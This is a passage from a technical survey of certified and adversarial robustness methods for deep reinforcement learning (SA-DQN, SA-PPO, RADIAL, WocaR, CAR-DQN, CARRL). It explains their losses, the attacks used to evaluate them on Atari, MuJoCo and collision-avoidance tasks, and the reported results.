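Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) is another method for continuous actions. Its policy network π outputs a single deterministic action, and a critic network estimates the Q-value of that action. Total variation can't measure how far a perturbation moves this action, because the distance is 1 whenever two actions differ. Zhang and colleagues therefore considered a policy that adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the action. If a perturbation moves the action by a small distance d, the total variation distance is then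 about 0.4·d/σ. (Their formula has 0.8 because it omits the factor of one half in the definition of total variation, but κ absorbs the difference.) The penalty in SA-DDPG is thus proportional to the largest distance ‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖ over B(s). The theorem covers only the policy with noise.

For DQN, the aim is to keep the top-ranked action in first place. Let a* be the action that the network prefers at the true state s. The penalty is

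max{ max over ŝ in B(s) of max over a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ,a) − Q(ŝ,a*)], −c },

where c is a small positive constant. The inner part is the largest lead that any rival action can gain over a* under an allowed perturbation. A positive lead means that the action can change. Once a* stays ahead by at least c under every perturbation, the penalty stops at −c and no longer affects training.

The small network from the introduction shows how the penalty depends on the bounds. At x = 1 and ε = 0.2, action 1 leads by at least 0.2 under every perturbation, so with c = 0.1 the exact penalty is already at its floor. Based on separate intervals for the two Q-values, action 2 could lead by 2.4 − 1.8 = 0.6, so training on a loss computed from these intervals would keep changing the network. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by bounding the difference between the Q-values directly.

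Unlike the label used to train a classifier, a* is only the action the network currently rates highest. The penalty discourages changing a* just as strongly when it is wrong, so the ordinary DQN loss has to correct it. Zhang and colleagues gave the agent time to learn first. SA-DQN trains without the penalty for 1.5 million steps, raises ε to 1/255 over the next 4 million and keeps it there for the last half a million. SA-DDPG adds the penalty after the first half of its 2 million steps. SA-PPO applies the penalty from the start but raises ε gradually over three quarters of the training.

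### Finding or bounding the worst observation

All three penalties contain a maximum over B(s). Computing this maximum exactly for a neural network takes too long, so Zhang and colleagues tried two substitutes.

Convex relaxation gives an upper bound on the maximum. When training lowers this bound, the true maximum cannot exceed the new bound, at least for the states in the batch. The same calculation can produce certificates after training. For DQN, if the upper bound on every other action's Q-value minus the chosen action's Q-value is zero or less, this proves that the action cannot change.

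The alternative is gradient search, which starts from the true state and moves the observation step by step in the direction that increases the penalty, without leaving B(s). An adversary could show the observation it finds, but a worse one may exist, so the search gives only a lower bound on the maximum and cannot support a certificate. On one graphics card, training took about 15 hours for an ordinary DQN, 40 for SA-DQN with gradient search, and 50 for SA-DQN with convex relaxation.

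For SA-PPO, an ordinary gradient search that starts at the true state cannot move. The penalty is a squared difference between μ(ŝ) and μ(s), so it is never negative and equals zero at ŝ = s. The true state is therefore a minimum, where the gradient is zero. For example, if μ(x) = 3x and σ = 1, the penalty is 4.5(x̂ − x)² and its slope is 9(x̂ − x), which is zero at x̂ = x.

Zhang and colleagues solved this with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds Gaussian noise to every gradient step. The noise moves the observation slightly away from s, to a point where the gradient is nonzero and leads further away. It also helps the search escape local maxima. They used ten steps for PPO and five for DDPG. SA-DQN can use projected gradient descent, an ordinary gradient search that returns to B(s) whenever a step leaves it, because a rival action's lead usually has a nonzero gradient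 at the true state.

### Results on Atari games

Zhang and colleagues trained agents on four Atari games for 6 million frames and tested each over 50 episodes at ε = 1/255. Their attack used ten gradient steps to make the agent choose a different action. The table gives the clean score followed by the score under attack. The last column gives the action certification rate of the agents trained with convex relaxation.

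| Game | SA-DQN, gradient search | SA-DQN, convex relaxation | Certification rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 / 21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 | 1.000 |
| Freeway | 33.9 / 23.7 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 1.000 |
| BankHeist | 1,245 / 1,006 | 1,235 / 1,232 | 0.984 |
| RoadRunner | 34,032 / 20,402 | 44,638 / 44,732 | 0.475 |

Under this attack, ordinary DQN agents lost every point on Pong, and their scores fell to 0 on Freeway and 56 on BankHeist. The agents trained with convex relaxation scored almost as well as without it, and 50 attack steps did no more damage than 10.

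The agents trained with gradient search had a certification rate of zero on every game, even on Pong, where the attack did not lower their score. The gap between certification and performance was smaller on RoadRunner, where the convex agent had no certificate at more than half of its steps but kept its full score. The experiment does not show whether the relaxation failed to certify stable actions, some changes of action were harmless, or the attack missed the harmful ones.

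Zhang and colleagues also list scores for RS-DQN and conclude that SA-DQN does better on most games. Those scores come from a version of RS-DQN trained on attacked frames without a certified loss, and they were measured under only four attack steps. The underlying agents also differed greatly. On BankHeist, RS-DQN's clean score was 239 against about 1,240 for SA-DQN, but the ordinary DQN scored only 222 in Fischer and colleagues' work and 1,308 in Zhang and colleagues'. It is fairer to compare each certified agent with its own baseline. By that measure, certified RS-DQN lost 15 points of clean score on Pong and SA-DQN lost none.

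### Why attacks during training failed

A simpler defense is to attack the agent while it learns. For DQN, this means adding perturbed frames to the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which the network learns. Li and colleagues, in their 2026 work on risk-sensitive certificates, describe an early version in which the attacker chooses the perturbations that maximize the network's prediction error.

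When Zhang and colleagues attacked half of the training frames, the resulting DQN agent scored only 10 on Pong without an attack and still fell to −21 under one. PPO agents trained this way did worse and hardly learned to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Attacking half of the training steps reduced their clean return from 3,168 to 174, and attacking all of them reduced it to 6.

In image classification, a perturbed picture keeps its correct label, so the network can still learn from it. But an agent attacked during training takes worse actions, earns less reward and may never reach the states where good behavior is rewarded. Fischer and colleagues point out that such attacks can prevent learning altogether. The SA methods avoid this problem by collecting experience without an adversary. They use perturbed observations only to compute the penalty, so the perturbations cannot change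 what happens in the environment.

The failure may be specific to this simple method. For PPO, the training attack searched for observations to which the critic assigned a low value, and Zhang and colleagues consider that attack poorly suited to PPO. Such an observation resembles a bad situation, but the right action for that situation may do no harm in the true one.

### Stronger attacks on robots

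To test their continuous-control agents properly, Zhang and colleagues developed two attacks that do not depend on the agent's own critic.

The maximal action difference (MAD) attack uses SGLD to find the observation that changes the action distribution most. It needs only the policy network. Since it maximizes the same quantity that SA-PPO learns to reduce, SA-PPO should do well against it.

The robust Sarsa attack looks for the most harmful action instead of the largest change in action. The attacker first watches the fixed policy act and trains a new Q-network on the results with Sarsa, a standard algorithm for learning the Q-values of a given policy. The attacker then searches for the observation ŝ that minimizes Q(s, π(ŝ)), the estimated value of taking the misled action in the true state. A badly trained Q-network can have sharp dips that do not correspond to real losses and would mislead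 the search, so Zhang and colleagues add a penalty that keeps Q from changing much when the action changes slightly. Against ordinary PPO on Hopper, this penalty strengthened the attack, lowering the return from 2,757 to 779.

They ran five attacks on robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo: these two, the two combined, the critic attack and random noise. The table gives the clean return followed by the lowest average return under any of the five attacks.

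| Robot | ε | PPO | SA-PPO, gradient search | SA-PPO, convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 / 734 | 3,523 / 1,403 | 3,704 / 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 / 914 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 4,487 / 2,076 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 / 884 | 6,624 / 6,074 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

Each entry comes from 50 episodes of one trained agent. PPO results vary a lot between training runs, so Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 agents per method on each robot. The median SA-PPO agent was again clearly more robust than the median PPO agent, but the improvement depends on the attack. On Hopper, the MAD attack lowered the convex agent's return only from 3,704 to 3,443, while the robust Sarsa attack lowered it to 1,236. Training had reduced the largest change of action, but smaller changes could still make the robot fall.

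Other attacks can reduce returns below the lowest value in such a table. On Humanoid, a version of the Sarsa attack without the smoothing penalty reduced ordinary PPO's return to 716, below the 884 in the table. Learned attackers later reduced the returns of SA-PPO agents much further.

Gradient search gave the more robust agent on all three robots, although it offers no proof. One possible reason is that a loose upper bound penalizes changes that no real observation can cause, so the network loses useful flexibility in removing them. Gradient search penalizes only changes that an adversary could produce. However, the returns of individual episodes varied widely on Walker2d and Humanoid. The pattern also did not hold for the other algorithms. With DDPG, convex relaxation was much better on InvertedPendulum, a pole-balancing task, where the agent kept its full return of 1,000, compared with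 423 for gradient search. Convex relaxation was also better on Walker2d, while gradient search was better on Ant and Hopper. On Atari, convex relaxation was at least as good on every game.

The certificates for robots were much less useful than those for Atari games. For the convex SA-PPO agents, Zhang and colleagues computed upper bounds on the KL divergence of 0.12 on Hopper, 0.10 on Walker2d and 3.5 on Humanoid. The bounds for ordinary PPO were 32 on Hopper and Walker2d and 925,140 on Humanoid, even though these were computed with a tighter method. SA-PPO's bounds are far lower, but a KL divergence of 0.1 still lets the mean action shift by almost half a standard deviation, and the Humanoid bound allows a shift of 2.7 standard deviations. Theorem 5 gives a useful bound on the return only if the shift is below about 0.0125 standard deviations at γ = 0.99, assuming that rewards are never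 negative.

A tight limit on the action does not ensure a high return either. For SA-DDPG on Hopper, Zhang and colleagues proved that a perturbation could move the action by at most 0.05 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1 for each joint. Attacks still cut the return from 3,128 to 1,202. On InvertedPendulum, the proven limit was much looser, at 0.79, yet none of the five attacks lowered the return. A small error in torque can topple a hopping robot, but the pole-balancing agent evidently had time to recover from larger ones.

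### Choosing the weight

The theorem gives no practical value for κ, because the constant α would make the penalty overwhelm the ordinary loss. Zhang and colleagues tried six values of κ between 0.003 and 1 for PPO. The penalty is still used with similar hand-chosen settings. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for robust reinforcement learning, combines it with a learned adversary and sets its weight to 0.3 for four of six tasks, 0.1 for a driving game and 0.03 for HalfCheetah. The library searches for the inner maximum in only two steps.

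*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) uses the penalty for groups of agents that must reach their goals without colliding. The penalty's weight stays at zero early in training and then rises linearly to its final value. The paper uses this penalty rather than a generic heuristic because it derives from an explicit bound on value. The bound gives a reason to expect the penalty to help, but it is too loose to predict how much return the penalty will preserve, so the evidence for the size of the benefit comes from experiments.

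Andam and colleagues adjust the weight automatically during training. The designer chooses the largest acceptable loss under attack, such as 20% of the clean return. The algorithm estimates the loss from their corrected bound, raises the weight when the estimate exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. At γ = 0.99, a 20% limit would require an average total variation distance below 0.001, which is extremely strict. To stop the large constant from dominating, they rescale the gradient of the penalty to the same size as the gradient of the return before applying the weight. This added about 19 minutes to a training run of just over two hours. The adaptive weight raised the lowest attacked return on HalfCheetah and Walker2d compared with a fixed weight, but lowered it slightly on Hopper. Of the three limits they tried, 20% worked more consistently than 10% or 50%.

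## RADIAL, WocaR and CAR-DQN: training on bounds of value and loss

SA-DQN and SA-PPO penalize a change of action regardless of how much it reduces the return. A false reading that makes a car pass a rock on the right instead of the left may not reduce the return at all, while one that makes it accelerate instead of brake may end the episode. Later methods use bounds to account for such differences. RADIAL weights a possible change of action by the value it would lose. WocaR estimates the return under the worst attack, and CAR-DQN tries to reduce the largest error in the Q-values.

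### RADIAL: weighting the overlap

Oikarinen and colleagues mix the learning algorithm's ordinary loss with an adversarial loss computed from IBP bounds:

L = κ·L_ordinary + (1 − κ)·L_adv

The constant κ lies between 0 and 1, and κ = 1 gives ordinary training. For DQN, let Q_low(s,a) and Q_up(s,a) be the bounds on an action's Q-value over all observations in B(s). If the agent took action a in state s, the adversarial loss is a sum over the other actions y:

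L_adv = Σ_y Q_diff(s,y) · max{0, Q_up(s,y) − Q_low(s,a) + η},

where Q_diff(s,y) = max{0, Q(s,a) − Q(s,y)} and η = ½·Q_diff(s,y).

The term Q_up(s,y) − Q_low(s,a) is the overlap between the two intervals, and a negative value certifies that y's Q-value cannot exceed a's under any allowed perturbation. With the margin η added, the loss reaches zero only when the gap between the intervals is at least half the difference between the unperturbed Q-values.

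The factor Q_diff determines how much an overlap matters. In both cases below, a perturbation can move each Q-value by up to 3.

| Choice | Q-values | Intervals | Q_diff | Overlap plus margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake or accelerate | 10 and 5 | [7, 13] and [2, 8] | 5 | 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 | 17.5 |
| Pass left or right | 10 and 9.9 | [7, 13] and [6.9, 12.9] | 0.1 | 5.9 + 0.05 = 5.95 | 0.595 |

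The intervals for left and right overlap much more, but the loss is about 30 times smaller because the wrong choice is worth only 0.1 less. If the two actions had equal value, the loss would be zero. SA-DQN's penalty, computed from the same intervals, would be 1 for braking and 5.9 for passing the rock, so it would be larger where the wrong choice does less harm.

Oikarinen and colleagues treat Q_diff as a constant during training, because otherwise the network could reduce the loss by giving all actions the same value. The weight still depends on the network's own estimates, so if the network wrongly gives braking and accelerating equal values, the adversarial loss does not penalize the overlap.

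Overlap between a few intervals has no direct counterpart when actions are continuous. For PPO, Oikarinen and colleagues therefore compute an upper bound on the clipped loss under perturbation. PPO's loss falls when a good action (one with a positive advantage) becomes more probable and rises when a bad one does. The worst case is thus the lowest probability that a perturbation can give a good action, or the highest it can give a bad one. RADIAL uses these bounds in the PPO loss in place of the action's current probability.

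Suppose a policy samples a torque of 0.5 from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a perturbation can move the mean anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2. Moving the mean to −0.2 multiplies the probability density at 0.5 by 0.887, and moving it to 0.2 multiplies it by 1.083. If the torque has an advantage of 2, the worst-case loss before any update rises from −2 to −1.77. If the advantage is −2, it rises from 2 to 2.17. PPO's clipping does not limit this increase, because it only stops the loss from improving too far. SA-PPO would penalize the same shift of the mean equally whatever the sampled action's advantage, while here the shift barely raises the loss if the advantage is near zero.

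### WocaR: the worst action an attacker can cause

The Q-values in RADIAL's loss measure how much return a wrong action loses if nobody attacks the agent afterwards. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, show why ignoring later attacks is a problem with an example of two routes home. Both avoid rocks and earn the same reward, but one passes close to a bomb, where even a slight steering error is fatal. Making the policy less sensitive to perturbations reduces the steering error but gives the agent no reason to take the safer route. Their method, worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning (WocaR), therefore estimates the return under the worst attack and trains the policy to raise it.

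Let A_adv(s) be the set of actions that the policy takes on at least one observation in B(s). For a policy without randomness, the worst-attack value of an action satisfies

Q_w(s,a) = E[ r + γ · min over a′ in A_adv(s′) of Q_w(s′,a′) ].

The agent takes action a, and the attacks begin in the next state s′. Like the SA-MDP's equation for the worst adversary, this equation has exactly one solution, but here the adversary chooses among the actions it can make the agent take instead of among observations.

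WocaR uses bound propagation to find the set, excluding any action whose upper bound is no higher than another action's lower bound. For example, suppose a car earns a reward of 1 and arrives in a state s′ with a truck close behind it.

| Action in s′ | Bounds on the policy's Q-value | In the set? | Worst-attack value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer left | [4.0, 5.0] | yes | 2 |
| Steer right | [4.5, 6.0] | yes | 8 |
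| Brake | [1.0, 2.0] | no | −5 |

At γ = 0.9, the training target for the previous action is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. If the bounds were tight enough to rule out steering left, the target would be 8.2. If they were too loose to rule out braking, it would be −3.5.

Loose bounds can only add actions to the set, and a minimum over a larger set cannot be higher. The exact solution of the equation with the enlarged set is therefore a lower bound on the worst-attack value. WocaR instead trains a neural network, the worst-attack critic, to match targets such as 2.8 on a sample of transitions, and the network's output can exceed the exact solution. If the critic estimates the value of steering left as 4 instead of 2, the target becomes 4.6, and later updates carry the error back to earlier states. Such errors are especially likely for actions that only an attacker would cause, because the agent seldom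 takes them and the stored experience contains few of their results. With continuous actions, WocaR searches for the minimum with 50 steps of gradient descent, which may stop at too high a value.

In principle, one could restore the lower bound by subtracting the largest possible error from the critic's values. If the critic is within e of its exact target for every state and action, that error is at most e/(1−γ). But at γ = 0.99, an e of 0.1 means subtracting 10, and a sample of transitions can't establish e for all states. The critic is still useful for training. Liang and colleagues found that on the simulated robots Walker2d and Ant, its estimates followed the trend of the returns under the strongest attack, though on a different scale because training normalizes the rewards.

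WocaR-PPO adds a multiple of the worst-attack value to the advantage, so actions that remain good under attack become more probable. WocaR-DQN chooses its actions with a separate Q-network, whose training targets mix ordinary and worst-attack values. The weight of the worst-attack value is zero for the first 2 million steps and then rises to 0.5. (The formula in the paper's pseudocode has the two weights the wrong way round for this schedule.)

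Both versions also keep the SA penalty on changes of action, but multiply it by an estimate of how much the choice of action matters in that state. For DQN, the estimate is the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values. In Pong, this difference is large when the ball is near the agent's paddle. The Walker2d agent learned to lower its body under this training, which makes a fall less likely when an action is slightly wrong.

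### CAR-DQN: reducing the largest error

Li and colleagues argue that ordinary DQN agents are fragile because training reduces an average error, which can be tiny even when every state has a harmful observation nearby.

Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. Action A is worth 1 in every state and action B is worth 0. A learned Q-function is correct except in ten spikes, each 0.0001 wide, at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, where its value for B is 2. The spikes cover 0.1% of the states, so the average error for B is 0.002. Without an adversary, the agent chooses correctly in 99.9% of states. But every state is within 0.05 of a spike, so at ε = 0.05 an adversary can make the agent choose B every time. This can also happen when the average squared error is small, or the average of any higher power, because narrowing the spikes brings these averages as close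 to zero as one likes.

The largest error in this example is 2. If it were below 0.5, the network would rate A above 0.5 and B below 0.5 everywhere, so no observation would be harmful. In general, errors smaller than half the gap between the values of the best two actions cannot change the agent's choice. The example shows that a network with a small average error can be fragile, but not that ordinary training must produce such a network. Reducing the largest error is also not the only remedy, since SA-DQN and RADIAL achieve robustness with other losses.

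The true Q-values are unknown, so CAR-DQN (consistent adversarial robust DQN) works with the Bellman error, the difference between a Q-value and its training target. Dividing the largest Bellman error by 1 − γ gives a limit on the largest error in the Q-values. Finding the largest Bellman error over all states is infeasible, so for each transition i in a training batch, CAR-DQN computes

e_i = max over ŝ in B(s_i) of | r_i + γ·max Q(s_i′,a′) − Q(ŝ,a_i) |.

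With IBP, the bound on the error depends only on the two ends of the interval for Q(ŝ,a_i). If the target is 3 and the interval is [2.4, 3.4], the bound is 0.6, the distance from the target to the farther end. CAR-DQN then weights each transition in proportion to exp(e_i/λ). At λ = 1, errors of 0.1, 0.5 and 2 receive weights of 0.11, 0.16 and 0.73. As λ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the largest error, and as λ approaches infinity, the result becomes the plain average.

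The formula compares the Q-value at the false observation ŝ with a target from the true state s, because the environment never continued from ŝ. This works well if nearby states have similar rewards and transitions. But if the correct value of an action differs by 0.4 between s and ŝ, a network that brings e_i to zero gives both states the same value, so its value for ŝ is wrong by 0.4. Li and colleagues acknowledge that reducing this substitute loss too far may increase the error it replaces.

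They also varied λ. The table gives scores under a ten-step gradient attack at ε = 1/255.

| Training loss | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error without perturbation | −21.0 | 0.0 | 27 | 0 |
| Average of e_i (infinite λ) | 20.7 | 30.9 | 1,316 | 36,760 |
| Weighted toward large e_i (λ = 1) | 21.0 | 33.2 | 1,357 | 48,230 |
| Largest e_i only (λ = 0) | 21.0 | 31.5 | 1,289 | 24,540 |

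Most of the improvement comes from using the worst observation around each state, since even the plain average of e_i makes the agent robust. Extra weight on the largest errors helps a lot only on RoadRunner, and using only the largest error does badly there because each update leaves out the rest of the batch. The evidence for the largest-error theory is weaker than it looks from comparing only the first and third rows. Oikarinen and colleagues tried a loss for DQN that is close to an average of worst-case errors. It is an upper bound on the ordinary loss under perturbation, but they got better results with the overlap loss.

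In 2025, Li and colleagues extended the approach to policy networks. They wrote PPO's objective as an average of divergences between action distributions and argued that a small average again does not rule out harmful observations. Their method, CAR-PPO, instead reduces an approximation of the largest divergence.

### Scores under attack

Oikarinen and colleagues trained their DQN agents at ε = 1/255 and attacked them with perturbations of that size and larger, using ten gradient steps. On RoadRunner, RADIAL and SA-DQN were almost equal at 1/255, with 44,445 and 44,300 points. At 3/255, RADIAL scored 39,560 and SA-DQN scored 20,170. At 5/255, their scores were 23,820 and 3,350. On Pong at 5/255, RADIAL still won every point, while SA-DQN's score fell to −19.75.

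An agent may also withstand such an attack without robust training. An ordinary agent trained with A3C, a policy-gradient method, scored 31,040 on RoadRunner at 1/255, where ordinary DQN scored zero. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute A3C's robustness partly to its different network, whose max-pooling layers suppress many small input changes, and partly to its more random training.

The attack sometimes raised the score, as on Freeway, where RADIAL scored 33.2 without an attack and 33.4 at 3/255. The attack is designed only to change the agent's action, and the new action may be better. Finding perturbations that lead to a low return requires a different kind of search, so Liang and colleagues also used an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. Their results table at 3/255 includes a one-step attack that lowers the probability of the agent's preferred action.

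| Agent | RoadRunner, ten-step | RoadRunner, one-step | RoadRunner, learned | BankHeist, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | 20,678 | 4,214 | 5,516 | 489 |
| RADIAL | 38,576 | 8,476 | 1,290 | 508 |
| WocaR | 38,720 | 10,545 | 8,239 | 754 |

The ten-step attack was far from the worst case, since even the one-step attack did much more damage. RADIAL's large lead over SA-DQN on RoadRunner disappeared under the learned attacker. WocaR did best, as expected of a method that considers later attacks, but it also lost about four fifths of its score. These results are for perturbations three times as large as those used in training. At 1/255, all three agents scored between 36,000 and 39,000 points under the learned attacker.

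At 1/255, CAR-DQN has only a small lead on games where the other methods already do well. Under the ten-step attack on BankHeist, Li and colleagues report scores of 1,348 for CAR-DQN, 1,342 for RADIAL, 1,312 for WocaR and 1,232 for SA-DQN. On RoadRunner, CAR-DQN scores 48,230 and SA-DQN scores 44,960.

On robot tasks, under the attack that maximizes the change in action at ε = 0.15, RADIAL's return was higher than SA-PPO's on Hopper (2,499 versus 2,248) but lower on HalfCheetah (4,009 versus 4,173). Liang and colleagues tested each robot under five attacks, two of which used learned attackers. Across these attacks, WocaR's lowest return on Hopper at ε = 0.075 was 2,390, compared with 1,439 for RADIAL and 856 for SA-PPO. WocaR also had the highest minimum return of the three on Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant.

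The newer methods take less time to train than SA-DQN. The hours below are comparable only within a row, because the two papers used different training lengths and hardware.

| Training | SA-DQN | RADIAL | WocaR | CAR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million frames (Liang and colleagues) | 35 | 17 | 18 | – |
| 4.5 million frames (Li and colleagues) | 27 | 12 | 20 | 14 |

None of these scores is a guarantee, even though all three methods can train on proven bounds. The bounds in the loss apply only to the frames in a training batch and to the network at that point in training. Because the bounds don't cover new frames, Oikarinen and colleagues consider the usual name, "certified defense", misleading. They also warn that non-experts may think "certified defense" and "robustness" include protection from changes in the environment, and rely on the agents too much.

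Robustness can carry over to new situations even without a certificate. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this on ProcGen, a set of games with automatically generated levels. On unfamiliar levels of Fruitbot, attacks at 5/255 reduced ordinary PPO's score from 26.1 to 8.5 and RADIAL's from 26.1 to 25.8.

### Interval bounds against radio jamming

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty*, use an overlap loss for a simulated radio link with three jammers, which transmit interference on its channels. The agent measures the jamming power and selects a channel every 3 milliseconds. Every millisecond it also selects the transmission power and the modulation (how the signal encodes data). The perturbation comes from sensor error, not from the jammers, and can shift the reading of each jammer's power by up to 10 watts.

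IBP bounds the Q-value of every action, and the loss sums the amounts by which other actions' upper bounds exceed the preferred action's lower bound. Unlike RADIAL's loss, it does not weight these amounts by the difference in value between the actions, so it also pushes apart the Q-values of equally good actions. An additional function in the output layer narrows the intervals.

The agent achieved 2.38% less throughput than an ordinary agent trained on exact readings. In 200 runs with random errors of up to 10 watts, its decisions stayed stable, though only about 83% of them matched those of the ordinary agent with exact readings. Random errors seldom include the worst one, so these runs do not prove that the bounds hold.

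The interval formula in the paper's appendix is wrong for negative weights. It computes each neuron's lower limit from the lower limits of its inputs, and its upper limit from their upper limits. A weight of −2 turns the interval [1, 2] into [−4, −2], but the formula gives a lower limit of −2 and an upper limit of −4. If Zhao and colleagues used the formula as printed, their intervals would not certify any decision.

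## CARRL: choosing a certified action at run time

*Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) introduced CARRL, which uses bounds to choose an ordinary DQN agent's actions without changing its weights. RADIAL, WocaR and CAR-DQN instead use bounds to change the weights. Everett and colleagues later added a guarantee on the action CARRL chooses and tested it on more tasks.

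### The rule

When the agent observes ŝ, the true state may be anywhere in the box B(ŝ) around it. For every action, CARRL computes a number Q_low(ŝ,a) that is no higher than the network's Q-value for that action in any of these states. It then takes the action

a = argmax over a of Q_low(ŝ,a), where Q_low(ŝ,a) ≤ min over s in B(ŝ) of Q(s,a).

At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It forms the box by allowing each coordinate i of the observation an error of up to ε_i.
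2. It passes the box through the network with a convex relaxation called Fast-Lin, which encloses each ReLU between two parallel lines. This gives a linear function A·s + Γ for each action that never exceeds the action's Q-value in the box.
3. It finds the minimum of each function over the box, which is A·ŝ + Γ − Σᵢ ε_i·|A_i|.
4. It takes the action with the highest minimum.

The third step needs no search. If A = (2, −3) and the two coordinates can be off by up to 0.1 and 0.2, the error can lower the function's value by at most 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. A coordinate with ε_i = 0 adds nothing to the sum.

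Suppose a car approaches a crossing, and its sensor may misplace another vehicle by up to ε.

| Action | Q-value at the observation | Guaranteed range over the box |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 5.0 | [1.0, 9.0] |
| Brake | 4.8 | [4.5, 5.1] |

The ordinary rule picks "go" because 5.0 is more than 4.8. CARRL picks "brake" because its worst-case value is 4.5, compared with 1.0 for "go". If the reading is exact, braking is worth 0.2 less than going. If the other vehicle is closer than it appears, going may be worth only 1.0. The two actions' ranges overlap, so they give no per-step certificate, but CARRL can still choose between the actions.

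Everett and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse the chosen action can be than the best action in the true state. The limit is the highest upper bound among all actions minus the lower bound of the chosen action, here 9.0 − 4.5 = 4.5. It holds even though the agent doesn't know the true state or which action is best there.

This certificate does not prove that braking is the better choice. "Brake" is the only action that could beat "go", so choosing "go" loses at most 5.1 − 1.0 = 4.1, compared with 4.5 for "brake". A designer who wanted to minimize the largest possible loss relative to the best action would therefore choose "go". CARRL instead maximizes the worst-case value, which makes sense when a low value means a crash.

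### Collisions, cart-pole and Pong

In the main experiment, a simulated robot moves at 1 meter per second and chooses among 11 heading changes, up to 30 degrees to either side. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, −0.25 for colliding with another moving agent and 0 if it does not arrive in time. Only the other agent's position is uncertain. The attack takes one gradient step toward an observation that makes the robot choose its lowest-valued action.

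Raising CARRL's ε reduced collisions under both attacks and random noise, especially when the errors were large, such as attacks of 0.23 meters. In one example from Lütjens and colleagues, each agent had a radius of 0.5 meters and noise could shift the observed position by up to 0.4 meters in each direction. The ordinary agent crashed, while CARRL with ε = 0.1 reached the goal.

A simpler defense is to treat the other agent as larger than it is. In two situations that Everett and colleagues examined, this gave lower Q-values than CARRL's bounds, so it was more cautious than CARRL. CARRL also reduced collisions with an agent that deliberately tried to hit the robot, even though the robot's readings were exact. The robot kept a greater distance because it allowed for errors in the other agent's position.

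In cart-pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns 1 per step, up to 200. An attack of size 0.075 on all four coordinates cut the ordinary agent's return from 200 to 105, and CARRL with ε = 0.1 restored it to 200. In the earlier paper, random noise of up to 0.25 cut the return from 199 to 141, and CARRL with ε = 0.05 raised it to 180.

These attacks target the ordinary rule by searching for an observation that would make a DQN agent choose badly. They don't account for how CARRL will respond to that observation, so an attack designed for CARRL could do more damage.

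The Pong experiment uses CARRL's rule but not its bounds. The adversary moves the ball down by up to seven pixels. The defense finds the ball in the image, moves it up by each whole number of pixels from 0 to ε, and runs the network on each version. It then takes the lowest Q-value of each action, which is the exact minimum over these versions. Over 50 games per setting, this recovered much of the lost score. However, the defense relied on knowing that the adversary only moves the ball downward. Listing the possibilities would be impossible if thousands of pixels could all change independently.

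On one desktop processor, CARRL took 0.68 milliseconds per decision on cart-pole, compared with 0.24 for the ordinary network. For collision avoidance, the times were 1.85 and 0.30 milliseconds. The first version needed about 20 milliseconds because it handled the 11 actions one after another. The networks were small, with two layers of 4 neurons for cart-pole and two layers of 64 for collision avoidance.

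Wu and colleagues, who developed CROP, consider CARRL suitable only for inputs with few dimensions. They left it out of their Atari tests but compared it with SA-DQN, RADIAL and other methods on cart-pole and a simulated highway, using certificates based on random noise. On the highway, CARRL did well when the noise was small, and RADIAL had higher certified returns when the noise was large. On cart-pole, CARRL gained an advantage as the noise increased, although RADIAL sometimes had a higher certified return.

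### Choosing ε

If ε is smaller than the real error, the true state may lie outside the box, and the lower bounds and the certificate may not hold. CARRL can still improve performance, as it did in the cart-pole test with random noise, where the noise was up to five times as large as ε and the guarantee therefore did not apply.

A larger ε keeps the guarantee valid but makes the agent more cautious. In the collision task, the return rose until ε was about 0.1 and fell sharply above about 0.2. At ε = 2, the robot ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal, even with exact readings. On Pong, the score generally peaked when ε was close to the size of the attack and fell beyond that. Under random noise, the best ε was smaller than the largest possible error, because most random errors are well inside the box, while the attack's errors are at its edge.

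Part of this caution comes from loose bounds. Suppose the input to a ReLU lies between −1 and 3. Fast-Lin's lower line has a slope of 3/4 and reaches −0.75 at the left end, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. If the input range doubles to [−3, 5], the line reaches −1.875. In one collision example with a large ε, the lowest Q-value that Everett and colleagues found for an action was 0.30, while the lower bound was 0.16.

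Loose bounds affect the agent's choice only if they change how the actions rank. Everett and colleagues compared CARRL with a linear-programming method that gives tighter bounds but takes much longer. For ε below 0.1, the two methods chose the same action more than 99% of the time. CARRL did slightly better than the tighter method when ε was too small and slightly worse when it was too large, since loose bounds act much like a larger ε. For larger boxes, they suggest replacing Fast-Lin with CROWN, which can adjust the slopes of the lines.

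Many sensors have no upper limit on their error. For a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ, Everett and colleagues suggest setting ε = 2σ, which covers about 95% of readings. That figure applies to one coordinate at one step. If errors are independent, there is about a 99% chance that at least one of 100 readings falls outside the box. Everett and colleagues leave open how to adjust ε during operation when the size of the error is unknown, without losing the guarantee.

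### Combining the rule with robust training

Everett and colleagues added CARRL to networks that had learned from exact observations. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that bounds can be loose for networks trained in the ordinary way, so robust training should make CARRL less cautious.

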